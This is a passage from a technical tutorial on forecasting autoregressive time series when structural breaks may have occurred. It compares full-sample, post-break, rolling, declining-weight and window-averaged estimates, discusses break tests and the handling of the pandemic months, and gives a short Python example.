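| Error standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 (φ = 0.9) | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.506 | 0.515 |

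Even after the very large change in φ, adding ten old observations to 20 new ones did no harm, though adding 100 did a lot. After the mean shift, more old data always helped. Pesaran and Timmermann infer that an expanding window is hard to beat when the mean shifts by this much. Their inference is right for their experiment, but with φ = 0.9 a shift of 1 moves the one-step forecast by only 0.1. The earlier calculations suggest that ignoring the same shift would harm forecasts much more ten steps ahead, or at every horizon in a less persistent series.

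Old data can also reduce bias in autoregressions when φ has fallen. Least squares underestimates φ in short samples, and observations from before the fall raise the estimate. When φ fell from 0.9 to 0.6, including three old observations gave the smallest bias, even with 100 new ones. If φ has risen, old data lower the estimate and add to the bias.

### Testing for a break that matters

Ordinary tests check whether the parameters changed at all. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, test whether the change is large enough for the post-break sample to give better forecasts than the full sample.

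Their statistic is the squared difference between the forecasts that the pre-break and post-break coefficients give from today's data, divided by the estimated variance of that difference. A large change in φ therefore has little effect on the statistic when the series is near an unchanged mean, because both sets of coefficients then give almost the same forecast.

The critical values are also higher, because the null hypothesis is a break just large enough that forecasts with and without the old data are equally accurate, rather than no break. When the break date is known, the 5% critical value is 7.00 instead of 3.84. Suppose the mean is known to be zero and the estimates of φ from before and after the break differ by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.12 for the difference. The statistic is (0.30/0.12)² = 6.25, so the analyst can reject constancy but can't conclude that dropping the old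 data would improve the forecast.

The break-even change is larger still when the break date is uncertain. Boot and Pick find that it is about 3.0 standard errors for a break 15% of the way through the sample, 1.95 for one at the midpoint and 1.2 for one at 85%. An early break has to be larger because misjudging its date can discard a lot of useful data. With φ near 0.5 and 200 observations, φ would have to change by about 0.24 at the midpoint before the post-break sample gave better forecasts. The 10% critical value of their test for a midpoint break is 14.13, about twice the 7.17 of the ordinary sup-F test for one coefficient.

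Boot and Pick applied both tests to 130 monthly US series, using windows of 120 observations and looking for breaks in the intercept. The sup-Wald test found a break in 22% of the AR(1) windows, and in 10% their test found a break that mattered for forecasting. In the AR(6) windows, the shares were 11% and 4%. Relevant breaks were common in some labour-market and consumption series but rare in prices and stock-market series.

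Reacting only to the breaks their test found, rather than to all those sup-Wald found, reduced the mean squared error by an average of 5% for the AR(1) and 7% for the AR(6). These averages exclude forecasts for which no test found a break. They compare two ways of reacting to breaks, so they don't show that either is better than always using the whole window.

A 5% test is also a cautious rule for choosing a forecast, because it keeps the full sample unless the evidence against it is strong, even when the post-break forecast is probably slightly better. A weighted average of the two forecasts avoids having to choose between them. In Boot and Pick's simulations, such an average was more accurate than the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates, but when breaks were small the full-sample forecast was better still.

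### Windows, weights and averages

Forecasters who don't know whether or when a break occurred can use a method that adapts without testing for one. A rolling window drops old observations abruptly, while exponentially declining weights reduce their influence gradually. If each observation gets 5% less weight than the one after it, the estimate is about as precise as an equally weighted average of 39 observations.

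Another option is to estimate the model over several windows, all ending today, and average the forecasts. This also gives recent data more influence, because they appear in more of the windows. With windows of 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 observations and a model that estimates only a mean, each of the latest 20 observations gets about 15 times the weight of each of the oldest 20.

The next table shows the percentage by which estimating the mean with each of these methods increases the mean squared error. The observations are independent with a variance of 1, and their mean rises by 1 after observation 100.

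| Method | Observation 120, no shift | 20 observations after the shift | 100 observations after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 0.8% | 70% | 26% |
| Data since the correct break date | 5.0% (if a false alarm leaves 20 observations) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Rolling window of 40 | 2.5% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Weights declining by 5% | 2.6% | 15% | 2.6% |
| Average over windows of 20, 40, 60 and so on | 1.3% | 36% | 4.0% |

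Averaging over windows loses little accuracy when nothing has changed and roughly halves the extra forecast error soon after a shift, but it adapts more slowly than a short window. The post-break sample performs very well here because the forecaster knows the break date, which is rarely the case.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, studied a mean that shifts repeatedly at random dates. Suppose a shift comes once every 100 observations on average and has a typical size of one error standard deviation. By their formulas, the full-sample forecast from 200 observations has a mean squared error about 68% above the error variance, and averaging over all windows reduces the excess to roughly 26%. A rolling window of 17 observations, about the best length in this case, reduces it to 12%. In general, the best length is approximately

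√(3/(probability of a shift × variance of the shifts))

with the error variance set to 1. If the typical shift is half as large, the best window is twice as long.

This ranking depends on the shifts accumulating, so that the mean drifts further and further from its starting point. Eklund and colleagues also consider a mean that jumps to a new random value around a fixed centre. Old data then still help to estimate the centre, and in long samples the full-sample, rolling and averaged forecasts have the same mean squared error. For one-off breaks they find no clear ranking. In their simulations and in many UK and US series, averaging over windows often improved forecasts and lost little accuracy when changes were small or rare.

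They also quote Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, who viewed rolling windows less favourably and found that fixed rolling windows and declining weights were consistently among the worst methods, while model averaging was among the best. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on one short window.

In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) choose the estimation window by its recent forecasting record. The forecaster sets aside the latest observations, forecasts them with models estimated from many starting dates, and picks the date with the smallest average error. Alternatively, the forecaster averages the forecasts, weighting each one inversely to its past squared error. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest windows of at least two or three times the number of unknown parameters. That is too short for an autoregression, since an AR(1) with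 a constant could then be estimated from six observations, and the bias in the estimate of φ is severe in a sample that small.

Djogbenou's 2026 formula from the opening section also supports moderate windows, because it implies that doubling the history should lengthen the best window by only about 59% when coefficients change smoothly.

Most of these methods are weighted least squares with different weights. With the series in `y`, the following Python code produces one-step forecasts from an AR(1):

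```python
import numpy as np

def forecast(y, w, h=1):
    X = np.column_stack([np.ones(len(y) - 1), y[:-1]])
    s = np.sqrt(w)
    c, phi = np.linalg.lstsq(X * s[:, None], y[1:] * s, rcond=None)[0]
    f = y[-1]
    for _ in range(h):
        f = c + phi * f
    return f

n = len(y) - 1
age = np.arange(n)[::-1]                   # 0 for the latest row
full = forecast(y, np.ones(n))
rolling = forecast(y, (age < 60) * 1.0)
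declining = forecast(y, 0.95 ** age)
average = np.mean([forecast(y, (age < m) * 1.0)
                   for m in range(40, n + 1, 20)])
```

A forecaster who monitors for breaks, using boundaries like those in the section on testing, can move to the new data in stages. Eklund and colleagues keep the full-sample model until enough observations have arrived after the alarm to estimate a new one, then raise the new model's weight in equal steps until it replaces the old one. This limits the damage from a false alarm but slows the response to a real break.

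### Correcting the level

When the mean has shifted but φ has not, the forecaster can keep the old φ and change only the constant, c. The average of the last k forecast errors estimates how far c has moved. In the example with φ = 0.5 and a mean shift of 1, these errors average 0.5, so the forecaster adds about 0.5 to c.

Longer forecasts need the correction added to the constant at every step. Adding 0.5 at each step raises a ten-step forecast by almost the full 1, whereas adding it once to the forecast itself would leave the forecast about 0.5 too low.

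The correction adds noise with a variance of 1/k to the one-step forecast. It pays when

k > 1/(shift × (1−φ))²

again with an error variance of 1. This requires more than four observations when φ = 0.5 and the shift is 1, but more than 100 when φ = 0.9. The break-even point is the same at every horizon, because the bias and the noise grow by the same factor. In a persistent series, a forecaster may therefore suffer from a mean shift for years before there are enough data to correct it reliably.

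A cruder option is to forecast that the series will stay at its latest value. Eklund and colleagues note that Hendry has often recommended such simple devices, which may be biased but adapt immediately. For an AR(1) that has settled at its new level, the latest value forecasts better than the old model if the mean has shifted by more than one standard deviation of the series, and worse if it has shifted by less. This holds at every horizon and for any φ between −1 and 1. The threshold is 1.15 times the standard deviation of the errors when φ = 0.5, and 2.3 times when φ = 0.9. The latest value is useful in the first few periods after a large shift, but a re-estimated constant will eventually do better.

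### Letting the coefficients vary

A time-varying-coefficient model treats change as continuous. Each coefficient usually follows a random walk, and the Kalman filter updates it as each observation arrives. The gain in the updating formula from the section on computing the estimates no longer shrinks towards zero, so new errors keep moving the coefficients. For a series with only a wandering mean, the forecast weights on past observations decline exponentially with age in long samples.

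The main difficulty is deciding how fast to let the coefficients change. If they can change too freely, the estimates will follow noise. Models with time-varying coefficients had only limited success in Stock and Watson's study.

Later results are more encouraging for models that also let the error variance change. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, cite a study by D'Agostino and colleagues of US inflation, unemployment and the interest rate. A joint model with changing coefficients and volatility gave more accurate point forecasts than constant-coefficient models re-estimated either recursively or over rolling windows. When the model allows volatility to change, a burst of large errors need not look like a change in the coefficients. However, a single autoregression has less information for separating changes in volatility from changes in the coefficients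 than a joint model of three related series.

### Evidence from economic series

According to *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), Stock and Watson concluded in the 1996 version of their study that statistically significant parameter variation "might be only marginally significant from a forecasting perspective". Boot and Pick's break-even calculations give a reason for this.

Giacomini and Rossi also conclude in their review that the most obvious strategy, detecting a break and then re-estimating the model, does not forecast well in practice, partly because the estimated break date may be wrong. Even if the date is right, the new coefficients are estimated from less data, so a model that wrongly assumes constant parameters can forecast better.

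Bauwens, Koop and colleagues find breaks more important, reporting in *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* (2011) that breaks matter for forecasting in the vast majority of the series they examine. This is compatible with Boot and Pick's low percentages, because a series may have one break that ruins forecasts for a few years while most ten-year windows contain no break worth modelling. Bauwens and colleagues also find that no single method consistently forecasts best, although modelling the breaks formally is important in many cases.

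In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) argues that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change. Rossi therefore advises evaluating the forecasts themselves rather than testing the parameters, and tracking accuracy over time instead of relying on one average, which can hide changes. For example, Giacomini and Rossi report that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were more accurate than those of a survey of professional forecasters for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but that the survey caught up and eventually overtook them in the 1990s and 2000s.

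This is good advice for choosing between models, but a record of forecast errors takes time to build up, especially at long horizons, so it is least informative just after a break. The record also doesn't show what to repair. If errors have grown, the parameter tests can still help to show whether the mean, the persistence or only the error variance has moved.

### The pandemic months

In spring 2020, many economic series moved by many times their usual amount and then partly reversed. A few such observations can dominate a least-squares estimate.

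In a series of 240 observations with a mean of zero, φ = 0.5 and an error variance of 1, the sum of squared previous values is about 320. If the series falls to −20 in one month and rebounds to +10 in the next, before behaving normally again, these values and their aftermath raise the sum to about 853. The rebound also contributes −20 × 10 = −200 to the numerator, and the estimate of φ falls from 0.50 to about 0.03.

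A recursive plot would show a collapse in estimated persistence, although the process is the same before and after the two extreme months in spring 2020. A ten-year rolling window would not solve the problem quickly, since it would include those months until 2030. Starting a new sample in March 2020 would be worse, because those months would then have even more influence on the estimates.

The simplest remedy is to omit the rows in which the model predicts the extreme values. In the example, removing the rows for the fall and the rebound restores the estimate to 0.50. The later rows can stay because the series returns towards its mean at its usual rate there. The forecast must still start from the latest actual value.

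Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song took this approach with a vector autoregression, which forecasts several series jointly from their past values. They used eleven monthly and quarterly US series and excluded the crisis months from the estimation only. The forecasts were poor for the second quarter of 2020, but afterwards they were about as accurate as the median professional forecast. Schorfheide and Song concluded that excluding a few extreme months is a promising alternative to a complicated model of outliers.

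Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri instead keep the pandemic months but let the error variance jump in March 2020 and decline later. They estimate the size of the jump and give the noisy months less weight the larger it is. If the errors in the two extreme months of the example had a standard deviation of 20, their rows would get 1/400 of the normal weight and the estimate of φ would again be 0.50.

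Lenza and Primiceri agree that dropping the extreme observations can be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but they object to it for forecasting because the model then greatly understates uncertainty. If the error standard deviation were still five times its normal level, a 95% interval for next month should extend about 10 either side of the forecast, but a model estimated without the pandemic data would give about 2. This objection was decisive in 2020. In 2026, if the series has long since calmed down, omitting the pandemic months is usually sufficient unless the intervals are meant to allow for another shock of that kind.

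### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. Where two methods seem equally reasonable, averaging their forecasts is usually safer than choosing one.

| Situation | Forecast with | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| No clear change, or one below the break-even size | Full sample | Long horizons and φ near 1, where an undetected change can still matter |
| Large change at a known date, with enough data since | Post-break sample, or a weighted combination with the full sample | A short post-break sample, where bias in φ is severe |
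| Probable change of uncertain date or size | Average of forecasts from several windows | A very large recent shift, to which averaging responds slowly |
| Frequent shifts in the mean that accumulate | Rolling window or declining weights | Shifts around a fixed centre, where old data remain useful |
| Recent mean shift with φ apparently unchanged | Old φ with a corrected constant | The first few periods after a shift of more than one standard deviation, when the latest value may do better |
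| Change in φ with the same mean | Full sample for one-step forecasts; a combination for longer ones | A series far from its mean, where the choice matters most |
| Change in error variance only | Coefficients from all the data, with less weight on noisy periods; intervals from the recent variance | None if the coefficients really are constant |
| A few extreme months | Estimates that omit or downweight those months | Continuing high volatility, which requires wider intervals |
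| Coefficients and volatility that both keep changing | Time-varying coefficients with changing volatility | A record no better than that of a recursively estimated autoregression |
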